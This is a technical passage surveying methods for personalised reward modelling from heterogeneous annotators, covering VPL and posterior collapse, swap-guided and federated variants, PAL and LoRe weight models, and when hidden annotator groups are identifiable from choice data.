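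VPL was tested on predicting choices between texts in two language datasets. For Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Two types of simulated annotator both ranked birds first and rabbits last, but disagreed about the order of cats and dogs. UltraFeedback-P uses the responses in UltraFeedback, which have separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated annotator always prefers the response with the higher score on one attribute. UF-P-2 has two annotators, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and UF-P-4 has one for each of the four attributes.

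The table gives held-out accuracy in percent for models based on GPT-2. Distributional preference learning (Siththaranjan et al.) estimates how much a response's reward varies across people but cannot identify each person's preferences.

| Reward model | Pets, cats against dogs | Pets, all pairs | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 63.3 | 94.9 | 49.8 | 53.5 |
| Distributional | 70.6 | 95.0 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
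| VPL | 100 | 100 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

Much of the large gap on UF-P-2 comes from how Poddar and colleagues built the dataset. They removed every pair on which the two annotators agreed or had no preference, so the two disagree on all the remaining pairs and a pooled model cannot average more than 50% accuracy. VPL only has to identify which of the two annotators it has, and a single answer is enough. The encoder's questions also came from a fixed list (100 with GPT-2 and 16 with Llama2-7B), so it could have memorized each annotator's answers.

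UF-P-4 is harder because some of its questions don't distinguish between certain annotators. When Poddar and colleagues used only the honesty annotator's choices, the pooled model reached 77.0% accuracy and VPL 77.2%. If the other annotators are about as predictable, VPL closed roughly a third of the accuracy gap between a model that pools everyone and one that is given each annotator's identity.

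The encoder tolerates some careless answers. VPL still beat the pooled model when the researchers flipped 25% of the answers given to the encoder, but its advantage disappeared at 50%, where the answers carry no information. The researchers name the lack of realistic preference data from diverse people as a key limitation. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) later reported in *SynthesizeMe!* that, on real users, VPL scored below a pooled model with more training data.

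### Reading groups off a continuous space

VPL does not output groups or their shares of the population. To look for groups, a researcher can encode each annotator's choices and cluster the means of the resulting distributions, or plot the means in two dimensions. Poddar and colleagues plotted theirs with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other, and found separate clusters for the two annotators in UF-P-2.

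Those clusters come from how the data was simulated. Each point represents a set of answers from one of two simulated annotators, who follow fixed rules and disagree on every pair. Neither annotator cares about both helpfulness and honesty, so the simulation has no one who belongs between the clusters. Real annotators may weigh the two in any proportion. A better test would include simulated annotators whose weights are spread evenly, which a faithful encoder should map to a continuous band. K-means would still divide that band into as many groups as the researcher asked for.

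The t-SNE plot can also mislead. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, and it can split a continuous cloud of points into separate clusters. Distances in the original space have no fixed meaning either, since the reward model can make the same predictions from two distant vectors. The clusters may also partly follow topics, as with K-means on embeddings. Grouping annotators by the choices the reward model predicts for them on one common set of comparisons would avoid most of these problems.

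### Posterior collapse

The vector may also contain no information about the annotator, which leaves nothing to cluster. A reward model reads the full prompt and response, and the text is often enough to predict most choices. If the model learns to rely on the text alone, the latent vector no longer improves the first term of the bound, and the encoder can reduce the second term to zero by outputting the prior for every annotator. After this failure, called posterior collapse, VPL behaves like a pooled model, although it still outputs a vector for each person.

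In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) identified the problem in VPL. When they replaced the encoder's vector with random noise from the prior, the predicted probabilities hardly changed. During training, the encoder's means and log-variances drifted towards 0, their values in the prior. Kim and Kim suggest that this happens because preferences expressed in long texts are noisy and hard to compress into one vector, and because the reward model can do well without that vector.

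The size of the penalty cannot fully explain the collapse. Kim and Kim used values of β between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, so even a slight improvement in prediction should outweigh the penalty. On UF-P-2, VPL collapsed at the lowest of these weights but not at the middle one, although a larger penalty should make collapse more likely. It seems more likely that the encoder never produced a useful signal, so there was no improvement in prediction to offset even a tiny penalty.

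How much annotators agree probably matters too. The pooled model reached about 62% on Kim and Kim's version of UF-P-2, so the two types must agree on many of its pairs. If they disagreed on every pair, that accuracy would be impossible. A reward model that ignores the vector does no better than chance on the filtered data of Poddar and colleagues, but it gets most of the available accuracy on Kim and Kim's unfiltered version. Real annotators agree on many comparisons, so the unfiltered version is the more realistic test.

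Kalra and colleagues also report collapse in simulated control tasks with long action sequences or many variables. Across their six tasks, VPL's accuracy ranged from 3.6 percentage points below that of a single reward model to 0.4 points above it.

### Inverting a person's choices

Kim and Kim test whether the latent vector responds to preferences by constructing an imaginary annotator who sees the same prompts and responses but makes the opposite choice in every comparison. If the vector records what a person likes, reversing all the choices should change it.

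They ran this test on Pets with two sizes of language model. With Llama-3.2-3B, the means changed sign and the variances stayed the same, so the mean encoded the direction of the person's preferences. With Llama-3.1-8B, neither changed, which indicates collapse. VPL's accuracy was 99.7% with the smaller model and 75.3% with the larger one. The larger model still did well above the pooled model's 60.7%, so the collapse may not have been complete in every run.

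Passing the test doesn't prove that the vector is useful. If an encoder averaged the differences between preferred and rejected embeddings, its output would change sign perfectly, whatever the texts were about. The reward model's scores could still be unaffected by that output, so the comparison with random noise is also needed.

Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) turns the test into a training method. It makes three changes to VPL:

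- **A penalty for failing the test.** The encoder reads both the original and the inverted choices. The penalty is lowest when the two means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same direction.
- **A more flexible distribution.** A series of reversible transformations, called an inverse autoregressive flow, reshapes the Gaussian so that it can have several peaks. Each transformation shifts and rescales the vector. Information that reverses when the choices do controls the shift, and information that stays the same controls the scale.
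- **A stronger connection to the reward model.** The latent vector rescales and shifts the response's embedding instead of just being attached to it. Its influence can therefore grow when a person's preferences are clear and shrink when they are not.

Kim and Kim measured collapse by counting active units, the entries in the vector whose means vary noticeably between annotators. The table shows results, all in percentages, for their versions of the two UltraFeedback-P datasets. β is the same throughout, and the annotators are again simulated.

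| Language model and method | UF-P-2 accuracy | UF-P-2 active units | UF-P-4 accuracy | UF-P-4 active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, pooled | 62.3 | – | 57.1 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, VPL | 62.4 | 88 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SPL | 63.3 | 93 | 61.6 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pooled | 62.6 | – | 57.4 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, VPL | 62.7 | 91 | 57.1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SPL | 63.7 | 97 | 62.2 | 96 |

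SPL gains about five points over VPL with four types and one point with two. It did not collapse at any of the three values of β that Kim and Kim tried, while VPL collapsed at all of them on UF-P-4. SPL's training overhead was below 2%.

On UF-P-2, around 90% of VPL's units were active, yet VPL predicted choices no better than the pooled model. Active units show that the vector varies, but it may vary with the questions' topics or with noise. A developer who checked only the share of active units would wrongly conclude that VPL had learned people's preferences.

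The penalty's contribution is less clear than the method's name suggests. Removing the penalty while keeping the other two changes lowered accuracy only from 62.2% to 62.1% with Llama-3.1-8B on UF-P-4, but from 61.6% to 58.5% with Llama-3.2-3B. The flow seems to matter more consistently, although it too uses the inverted choices.

SPL's advantage also depends on having enough choices. The standard setting gives the encoder up to eight per person. When Kim and Kim cut this to between two and four, SPL lost most of its gain on UF-P-4, reaching 58.1% compared with 56.9% for both VPL and the pooled model.

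Inverting choices also simulates annotators who may not exist. The opposite of an annotator who prefers helpful responses is one who prefers unhelpful ones, and UF-P-4 has no such annotator. The penalty trains the encoder to detect the direction of each choice, but does not directly train it to distinguish annotators who value helpfulness from those who value honesty.

### A prior with several peaks

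The shape of the prior also affects collapse. A standard Gaussian has a single peak, so the KL penalty pulls every annotator towards the same point. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Gaussian with a mixture. It uses federated learning, in which choices stay on people's own devices (clients) and only model updates and summary statistics go to a central server. Collapse is a particular risk here because each client has little data, all from one person.

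The prior for each client is a weighted sum of the Gaussians that other clients produced in the previous round:

p(z) = Σ_j w_j × N(z; μ_j, σ_j²)

Each client learns its own weights w_j through the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise to a learnable score for every other client, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. A setting called the temperature controls how concentrated the weights are. At low temperatures, almost all the weight goes to one client, which approximates a discrete choice while still allowing training by gradient descent. Koo and colleagues use a temperature of 1, which leaves the weights fairly spread out.

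With this prior, the penalty is small for a client whose vector is close to those of like-minded clients, even if all these vectors are far from zero, so separate groups can persist. However, the latent vector remains continuous, and the weights refer to other clients instead of types, so they don't give each group's share of the population. The prior also cannot create groups by itself, because if all the clients' vectors have collapsed to zero, the mixture has its only peak there.

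Koo and colleagues therefore add a second mechanism. The server clusters the clients' mean vectors and assigns each client to one of two reference points, called prototypes. An extra penalty pulls each client's vector towards its prototype. For one of their two language models, they also remove the text-based part of the prediction in half of the training steps, which forces the model to rely on the latent vector.

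They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The choices came from real people, but the researchers created the groups by giving half the clients only helpfulness comparisons and the other half only harmlessness ones. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4o preferred the trained chatbot's responses to the untrained model's, using the language model Gemma-2B.

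| Method | Helpful, 10 clients | Harmless, 10 clients | Helpful, 100 clients | Harmless, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO, pooled | 52.3 | 83.1 | 41.2 | 75.3 |
| Federated VPL, standard prior | 66.8 | 89.2 | 53.3 | 80.4 |
| Mixture prior and prototypes | 73.2 | 96.3 | 60.2 | 92.5 |

In a separate experiment on clients it had not trained on, the full method had win rates of 63.2% for helpfulness and 91.2% for harmlessness, while federated VPL fell to 49.3% and 75.2%. But each evaluation used at most 30 responses, which would give a win rate near 60% a standard error of about 9 points, so the consistent ordering of the methods across settings is better evidence than any single difference.

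It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from inferring preferences. In the published formula, a given latent vector shifts the score for "A" by one fixed amount and the score for "B" by another, whatever the two responses contain. It can therefore favour the response in one position but cannot express a preference for harmless answers. The training algorithm also computes the vector from the comparison it then predicts, with the chosen response already marked, so the answer may leak into the vector. Federated VPL, which Koo and colleagues describe as collapsed, beats the pooled method by more than 14 points on helpfulness with 10 clients, a gain that a vector carrying no information could not explain.

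Their plots show the two types separating clearly during training, but these clusters also need to be read with caution. The prototype penalty would pull clients into two clusters even if their preferences varied continuously, and the researchers chose two prototypes to match the two groups they had created. The server's clustering is also designed to produce groups of equal size, so with ten clients split 8 to 2, it would assign at least three of the majority to the minority's prototype. The method still beat a pooled baseline at that split, but its clusters could not show how large each group was.

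## Does each annotator belong to one group, or mix several tendencies?

In EM, a posterior of 0.5 for each of two types means the annotator's type is still uncertain, not that the annotator is half one type and half the other. The mixture formula assumes everyone has a single type, which enough choices will reveal. An annotator who has both tendencies violates this assumption.

### Types, mixtures and spectrums

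*A Variational EM Method for Mixed Membership Models with Multivariate Rank Data* (Wang, Matsueda and Erosheva, 2015) uses opinions on drug policy to illustrate three ways people's views might differ. Citizens might vary along a continuous spectrum from punishment to rehabilitation. They might form discrete types that favour punishment, rehabilitation or education. Or they might have mixed membership, so that one person belongs partly to the rehabilitation type and partly to the education type.

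The argument for discrete types is mostly practical. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) assigns each annotator to one cluster, as a compromise between one model per person and one for everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences probably lie on a spectrum, but use types in EM-DPO because they are easier to interpret, easier to identify from limited data, and routinely used to approximate continuous preferences in psychometrics, economics and recommender systems. None of this is evidence that people come in types. The approximation should work well if annotators cluster tightly and badly if most of them fall between clusters.

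A continuous model avoids drawing boundaries between groups. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each person their own parameters, which measure how much each feature of a response matters to them. These parameters come from an unknown population distribution that may be continuous. As with VPL's latent vectors, anyone who wants groups has to divide the parameter space afterwards.

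The case for mixed membership comes partly from research on opinion polls. Wang and colleagues cite the political scientist John Zaller's theory that people answer a survey question by sampling from several considerations they hold. If so, one person's answers can follow different standards, and a model that assigns each person a single type is too restrictive.

### How much do people mix?

In a mixed membership model, annotator i has a weight w_i(k) for each tendency k, and every choice can come from a different tendency. Given the weights, the likelihood of the person's choices is

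L_i = Π_j Σ_k w_i(k) × p_k(i, j)

The sum over tendencies is now inside the product over choices, whereas in EM it is outside. *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) applies the same idea to pairwise comparisons. Each tendency has a reference ranking, and a constant controls how far choices differ from it.

Wang and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to a European survey commissioned in 1990, in which 11,872 people ranked policies on drugs, alcoholism and AIDS. They found three groups, which favoured punishment (32% of people), information campaigns (31%) and rehabilitation (15%). The remaining 21% belonged to two groups that the researchers had defined in advance, one for people who ranked policies in the order the questionnaire listed them and one for people who ranked at random.

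Most respondents mixed groups very little. The estimates imply that two choices by the same person come from the same group about 90% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone had the population's average weights. But about a quarter of respondents mixed groups significantly, and a model that assigns each person to one group would misdescribe them.

Some of that quarter may have combined a policy view with careless answers, since the two predefined groups also count towards mixing. Others may have held different views on different topics. When the researchers fitted the model to each question separately, the information group was much larger for AIDS than for drugs or alcoholism. The data are rankings of public policies, so the share of people who mix tendencies may be quite different when annotators compare chatbot responses.

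### PAL: a weighted average of ideal points

In a mixed membership model, an annotator switches between tendencies from one choice to the next. PAL (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) instead blends these tendencies into one standard for each person. It builds on the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. In that model, each response is a point in a space, each person has an ideal point, and people prefer whichever response is closer to theirs.

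PAL learns K shared points, called prototypes, and places each person's ideal point a_i at a weighted average of them:

a_i = Σ_k w_i(k) × prototype_k

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The reward is higher for responses closer to the ideal point:

r_i(response) = −‖ f(response) − f(a_i) ‖²

The function f is a neural network that maps the embeddings of the prompt and response to a space where distance should match people's sense of similarity. (The paper leaves out the minus sign and treats lower scores as better.) Passing the difference in reward through the logistic function gives a Bradley–Terry model.

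PAL trains f and the prototypes on all annotators' choices, but each annotator's weights depend directly only on that annotator's own choices. For a new annotator, PAL keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only the K weights.

The published version, *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a majority that preferred longer summaries and a minority that preferred shorter ones. With ten choices from each new person, PAL predicted 91.6% of their other choices, almost as many as for people in the training data (92.8%). A competing method that treats all new people alike reached about 55%. This experiment had only two opposed groups, so it didn't test whether PAL can describe people in between. In simulations that did, PAL recovered the ideal points of people located between the prototypes.

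### An annotator between two prototypes

Suppose f measures only length, with short answers at 0, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 2. There are two prototypes, at 0 and 2. The last three columns show the rewards of three annotators.

| Annotator | Weights | Ideal length | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Ben | (0, 1) | 2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Carla | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

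Carla likes medium answers best and is indifferent between short and long ones. Suppose a model has only two types, with Ana's and Ben's rewards, and both are equally common. Carla compares a short answer with a long one and happens to pick the short one. Ana's type gives this choice a probability of 0.98 and Ben's gives it 0.02, so the posterior for Ana's type is 0.98 after a single choice. If Carla had picked the long answer, the posterior for Ben's type would have been 0.98. Further choices move the posterior back and forth, but it is usually near 0 or 1 and doesn't settle at 0.5.

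The next table compares three descriptions of Carla. The last column is the probability that she would pick the medium answer if she saw all three answers at once.

| Description of Carla | Short over long | Medium over short | Medium out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, weights (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Mixed membership, weights (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Member of Ana's type | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

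If the algorithm assigns Carla to Ana's type, it predicts with near certainty that she will choose short answers over long ones, although she is indifferent between them. It also predicts that she prefers short answers to medium ones, when she prefers medium. Refitting the type's reward model to both women's choices then makes its predictions for Ana worse. If they make equally many choices on every pair, the refitted model ranks medium answers first, although Ana prefers short ones. A third type would fit Carla, but an annotator with weights of (0.25, 0.75) would then need a fourth.

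PAL and mixed membership give Carla the same weights but would lead to different chatbots. Under PAL, she should get medium answers, whereas under mixed membership she wants a short answer on some occasions and a long one on others, and would pick medium answers least often. Comparisons between short and long answers cannot show which description is right, because both predict that she chooses each with probability 0.50.

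### LoRe: a weighted average of reward functions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, average rewards instead of ideal points. Imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for every possible response to every prompt, filled with that person's rewards. LoRe assumes that the table has low rank, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. The table would have far too many columns to store, so LoRe learns B functions, called the reward basis, which can score any response y to a prompt x:

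r_i(x, y) = Σ_b w_i(b) × R_b(x, y)

As in PAL, the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. In the experiments, each basis function is a linear function of 4,096 numbers that a frozen reward model computes from the text.

Fitting has two stages. The first adjusts the basis and the training annotators' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It averages the loss within each annotator, so someone with 500 choices counts no more than someone with 50. The second stage keeps the basis fixed and fits a new annotator's weights from a few choices.

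LoRe gives each person a vector of weights rather than a category, but it can still represent types, because a vector such as (1, 0) describes a pure member of one. Bose and colleagues tested it on simulated annotators who combined ten existing reward models in different proportions. The sum of a person's squared weights is 1 if they follow a single reward model and 0.1 if they weigh all ten equally. This sum averages about 0.99, 0.92 and 0.55 in the three settings tested. Even in the last, which they call "near uniform", most people lean heavily on one or two reward models, so the experiment barely tests evenly mixed annotators. LoRe predicted choices best in all three settings, although a preprocessing bug was later found to have affected its published accuracies.

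PAL has a second version in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula. The first version also fits the formula if f is linear, because the average squared distance to the prototypes then differs from the squared distance to their average only by a constant that is the same for every response. In the example, averaging Ana's and Ben's rewards gives −2, −1 and −2. Each value is 1 less than in Carla's row, so the predictions are identical.

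An annotator with equal weights of (0.5, 0.5) may be indifferent to length rather than prefer medium lengths. This happens when one basis function rises steadily with length and the other falls at the same rate, so their average is flat.

### Opposite tastes and negative weights

Suppose LoRe has only one basis function, which gives longer answers higher rewards. Since the weights must add up to 1, every annotator has a weight of 1 and the same reward function. This is a pooled model, which cannot represent someone who prefers short answers. If the weight could be −1, it would reverse the function and represent that person.

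Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules on simulated annotators with conflicting tastes in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. With one basis direction, LoRe predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, about as well as guessing, while a model with signed weights predicted 89.0%. With two directions, LoRe reached 88.8% because it could learn one direction and its opposite. In general, one extra basis direction makes up for the lack of negative weights, so the restriction matters most when the basis is very small.

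Signed weights can also represent people outside the range of the prototypes. In the length example, an annotator whose ideal length is 3 would need weights of (−0.5, 1.5), but PAL can place this person no higher than 2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to new people outside the region that the prototypes enclose. But non-negative weights can be read as proportions, whereas a weight of −0.5 cannot describe how far someone belongs to a group.

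### Why a basis direction has no fixed meaning

Allowing negative weights makes the basis ambiguous. Suppose R₁ rewards caution and R₂ rewards brevity, and three annotators value caution equally but disagree about brevity. Their rewards can be written as weighted sums of R₁ and R₂, or of S₁ = R₁ + R₂ and S₂ = R₁ − R₂.

| Annotator's reward | Weights on R₁ and R₂ | Weights on S₁ and S₂ |
|---|---|---|
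| Caution plus brevity | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Caution minus brevity | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Caution only | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The first set of weights suggests that the annotators share a value and hold a range of opinions about brevity, while the second suggests two pure types and one person who mixes them. Both sets give the same rewards, so no amount of choice data could favour one reading over the other.

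Let V be the matrix whose columns are the basis directions, so that a person with weights w has the reward function Vw. For any invertible matrix M, replacing V with VM and w with M⁻¹w leaves this product unchanged, so every prediction stays the same.

Eldagla and colleagues point out that a change of basis can give a single direction any degree of similarity to a concept without changing any predictions. For example, a researcher might name a direction "the conservative axis" because annotators with conservative opinions have high weights on it, but an equally accurate basis could blend that direction with a taste for short answers. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only quantities that stay the same in every basis, such as a person's complete reward function.

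Researchers also need evidence beyond people's choices to name an axis. They could compare people's reward functions with their answers to a political survey, or test the functions on pairs of responses that differ only in political slant. They would need to check these test pairs too. When Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting texts for the same six concepts, the resulting directions mostly agreed, but those for "repetition" pointed in partly opposite ways.

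Requiring non-negative weights that add up to 1 reduces the ambiguity but does not always remove it. Suppose all annotators have ideal lengths between 0.5 and 1.5. If the prototypes are at 0 and 2, every annotator is a mixture, with no weight above 0.75. If the prototypes are at 0.5 and 1.5, the annotators at the two ends are pure types. Both versions predict the same choices, so one cannot tell from the weights alone whether these annotators are mixed.

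## What kinds of feedback make hidden groups identifiable?

A model of latent types is identifiable if, apart from renaming the types, only one set of parameters would fit unlimited data. If two sets predict exactly the same choices, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Identifiability depends on the model and on what researchers ask annotators to do. Anonymous choices between two responses often don't determine the types, but repeating a question, letting annotators abstain or adding a third response can supply some of the missing information.

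### An even split on one question

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B, and half the choices in an anonymous dataset favour each. Three different populations could produce this split. In the first, everyone is undecided and leans towards A on some occasions and B on others. In the second, half the annotators always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the interface requires a choice, so people pick at random. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first population, serve both groups in the second and ask a better question in the third.

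Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two options cannot separate these cases. They give each annotator a lean on the question, which is the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B, and describe the population by three numbers:

- **Average lean (μ).** The mean of the annotators' leans, from −1 to 1.
- **Lasting disagreement (τ).** The variance of the leans between annotators. It is zero if everyone is equally undecided.
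- **No-preference share (α).** The probability that a randomly chosen annotator has no strict preference when asked.

If people without a preference choose by a fair coin flip, the probability that an anonymous choice favours A is (1 + μ)/2. The data therefore determine μ and nothing else. The other two numbers can take any values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

An even split gives μ = 0, which fits three populations: the undecided one (τ = 0, α = 0), the opposed halves (τ = 1, α = 0) and the people with no preference (τ = 0, α = 1). Any blend of the three also fits. A lopsided result allows fewer explanations, but only a unanimous result leaves just one. If 80% of choices favour A, as in the earlier example of why identifiers matter, it could also be that 60% of people always prefer A and the other 40% have no preference.

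If two populations produce the same anonymous data, no statistical method can reliably tell them apart, because any test will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

### Asking again and letting people abstain

The lasting disagreement between annotators, τ, can be measured by asking the same people the same question twice. Two different annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, while one annotator's two answers differ with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, because both come from the same lean. The difference between these probabilities is τ/2, so doubling it gives τ.

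If people can abstain, the share who do gives α directly. The table shows what each kind of feedback would add at an even split.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person's two answers disagree | People abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone undecided | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed halves | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking people the same question repeatedly can identify a population split into opposed halves, but it can't distinguish an undecided population from one with no preference. Allowing people to abstain identifies the population with no preference, but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Saravanan and colleagues prove that both kinds of feedback are necessary to determine all three numbers.

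A simulation tested a decision rule on three kinds of question, where the right response was to average out noise, personalise or ask for more information. With anonymous choices alone, the rule performed near chance. Adding repeats let it identify the questions that called for personalising, but it confused the other two kinds. It recovered all three only when it had both repeats and abstentions. The researchers generated the data from the constructions in their own proofs, so the simulation checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about how annotators behave.

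When real people answer the same question twice, their two answers may not be independent given their lean. Suppose everyone is undecided, but half of them remember their first answer and repeat it. A person's two answers then disagree 25% of the time on average instead of 50%, and the formula gives a τ of 0.5 when the true value is 0. People without a preference may also answer by habit. If A is always on the left, and half of them always pick the left response while the other half always pick the right, repeated questions will make them look like two firmly opposed groups.

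Changing the conditions between repeats would expose the second problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes asking each annotator the same question again, for example at another time or with a different order, framing or set of instructions, and checking whether the answers agree. It calls an answer with no preference behind it a non-attitude. An annotator who switches from A to B whenever the two swap sides is probably giving non-attitudes. The method still requires judgement, because rewording a question may change its meaning, and a thoughtful person could then answer differently.

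Even when τ and α are accurate, they need interpretation. Annotators may keep disagreeing because they hold different values, or because they understood the instructions differently and stuck to their reading. Abstentions combine ties, refusals and pairs that annotators find impossible to compare.

Response times might help without requiring identifiers or extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person's evidence drifts towards one option until it reaches a threshold. The drift is faster when the difference in utility is larger, so a population split into two firmly opposed halves should answer sooner than a population of undecided people. The method estimates the threshold and the population's average preference together from anonymous choices and times. Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous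 choices alone cannot provide this average when annotators differ. On simulated data and on a dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards, the method did as well as a version that was given the threshold, while a method using only choices remained biased. However, it recovers only the average, not the groups behind it. Annotators of chatbot responses also spend much of their time reading, and the model would have to separate this from the time they spend deciding.

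Repeating single questions cannot reveal the groups either. Suppose two questions each split annotators into firmly opposed halves. There are two types of annotator if the same people choose A on both questions, but four if the two splits are unrelated. Repeating each question separately gives identical results in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers need to know how the same person answered both questions, or they need a model that connects the questions through features of the responses.

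### Opposite types cancel out

Chidambaram and colleagues analyze EM-DPO using a model of the second kind. The model describes each response by a known list of features, such as length and formality. A person's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights form the person's reward vector b. For a pair of responses whose features differ by d, the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the first is σ(b·d), where σ is the logistic function.

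Suppose half the population has the vector b and the other half has −b, so that each half likes exactly what the other dislikes. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the share of choices that favour the first response is

½ σ(b·d) + ½ σ(−b·d) = ½

If half the annotators like long, formal answers and half like short, casual ones, an anonymous dataset with one choice per person shows a 50% split on every pair. The split is the same if half like long, casual answers and half like short, formal ones, or if nobody cares about length or formality.

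When groups with opposing preferences differ in size, their choices only partially cancel. In the earlier example of pooling, an 80% majority that preferred plain answers and a 20% minority that preferred technical ones together chose the plain answer 74% of the time. A population in which 60% choose the plain answer with probability 0.9 and 40% choose at random gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 74%. If the minority's reward vector is the exact opposite of the majority's, the two populations match on every other pair too, because the choice probability in both is 0.2 + 0.6 σ(b·d). A developer with anonymous data could not tell whether a fifth of the annotators hold the opposite view or two fifths are careless.

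The general rule follows from the symmetry of the logistic function. If f(b) is the density of people with reward vector b, the data depend only on the difference f(b) − f(−b), because equal numbers of people at b and −b shift a choice probability away from ½ by equal amounts in opposite directions. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) proves this for a related model in which people always choose the option with the higher reward. It also shows that the difference can be recovered if the features range over all possible values and people's tastes are independent of the options they see.

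The difference f(b) − f(−b) is enough to identify the types when no type has an opposite. The density at b is at least this difference, so if the positive differences add up to 1, they account for everybody. In the example of 80% and 20%, they add up to only 0.6. The remaining 0.4 could be any pair of opposite types in equal numbers, or people who answer at random.

Gautier and Kitamura rule out opposites by assuming that all the reward vectors lie in one half of the space. This holds if everyone prefers the same direction on some feature, as buyers prefer lower prices. For chatbots, that feature might be accuracy. Suppose one type likes long, accurate answers and another likes short, accurate ones. These types aren't opposites, because the opposite of the first would like short, inaccurate answers. The data would contradict the assumption if the positive differences added up to less than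 1.

The assumption is less plausible for features such as length, formality or political slant, where neither direction is generally better. If people's tastes for these features follow a bell curve, some people have taste b and others have taste −b, for every b. In that case, researchers cannot determine the curve from anonymous binary choices unless they assume its shape.

### Why a third response helps

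Suppose A is long and formal, while B and C are short, casual and equally good. Half the annotators assign A a reward 2 higher than the other two responses, and half assign it a reward 2 lower. In the Plackett–Luce model, the first half picks A with probability e²/(e² + 2), or 0.79, and the second half with probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + 2), or 0.06. Together they pick A 43% of the time, compared with 33% for annotators with no preference. Those who dislike A can't push its share below zero, and they divide their choices between B and C. Opposite tastes therefore no longer cancel, even though each annotator makes only one choice and the data are anonymous.

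*The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, an economics paper by Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), gives the general proof. The proof starts from options with identical features, among which everyone picks at random, and slightly changes one feature of one option. The slope of the choice probability gives the population's average taste for that feature, the curvature gives the average squared taste, and each further derivative gives the average of a higher power. With two options, the logistic curve's second derivative and all its other even-numbered derivatives are zero at its midpoint, so this method can't recover the average squared taste, which shows how widely tastes vary. With three options, the second derivative is 2/27 times the average squared taste. The paper proves that none of the derivatives are zero with three or more options, so every average can be recovered.

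Chidambaram and colleagues apply a later version of this theorem to chatbots. A single top choice from each person identifies the whole distribution of reward vectors if these conditions hold:

- Every annotator chooses among at least three responses.
- The features vary continuously in every direction around the point where all the responses are alike.
- The prompts and responses that people see do not depend on their type.
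- The distribution of tastes does not have extremely heavy tails. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

The theorem also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features that the researcher knows. EM-DPO trains whole language models, whose rewards are more flexible, and extending the theorem to them is an open problem. EM-DPO assumes that prompts are assigned randomly. The third condition extends this assumption to responses, so it also fails if a chatbot adapts its responses to the person rating them.

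### Three simulated personalities

To test the difference, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people choosing the phrase that best fits their personality. Each phrase comes from a questionnaire and is scored on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, "act wild and crazy" scores +1 for extraversion. The population has three personality groups, each with a reward vector that weights the traits in that order. The first group (30% of people) has the vector (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), and the second (30%) has its exact opposite. The third (40%) has (0, 2, 0, 2, 0), so it values conscientiousness and agreeableness.

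Each simulated person chose once, from either two or three phrases. The table gives the reward margin and then the accuracy, as in the EM-DPO results on opinion polls.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.977 / 0.760 | 1.226 / 0.773 | 0.696 / 0.710 |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 0.152 / 0.584 | 0.423 / 0.584 | 0.729 / 0.634 |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 0.116 / 0.515 | 0.134 / 0.550 | 0.585 / 0.651 |
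| K-means, three phrases | 0.246 / 0.560 | 0.257 / 0.562 | 0.688 / 0.591 |
| K-means, two phrases | 0.222 / 0.544 | 0.223 / 0.547 | 0.546 / 0.584 |
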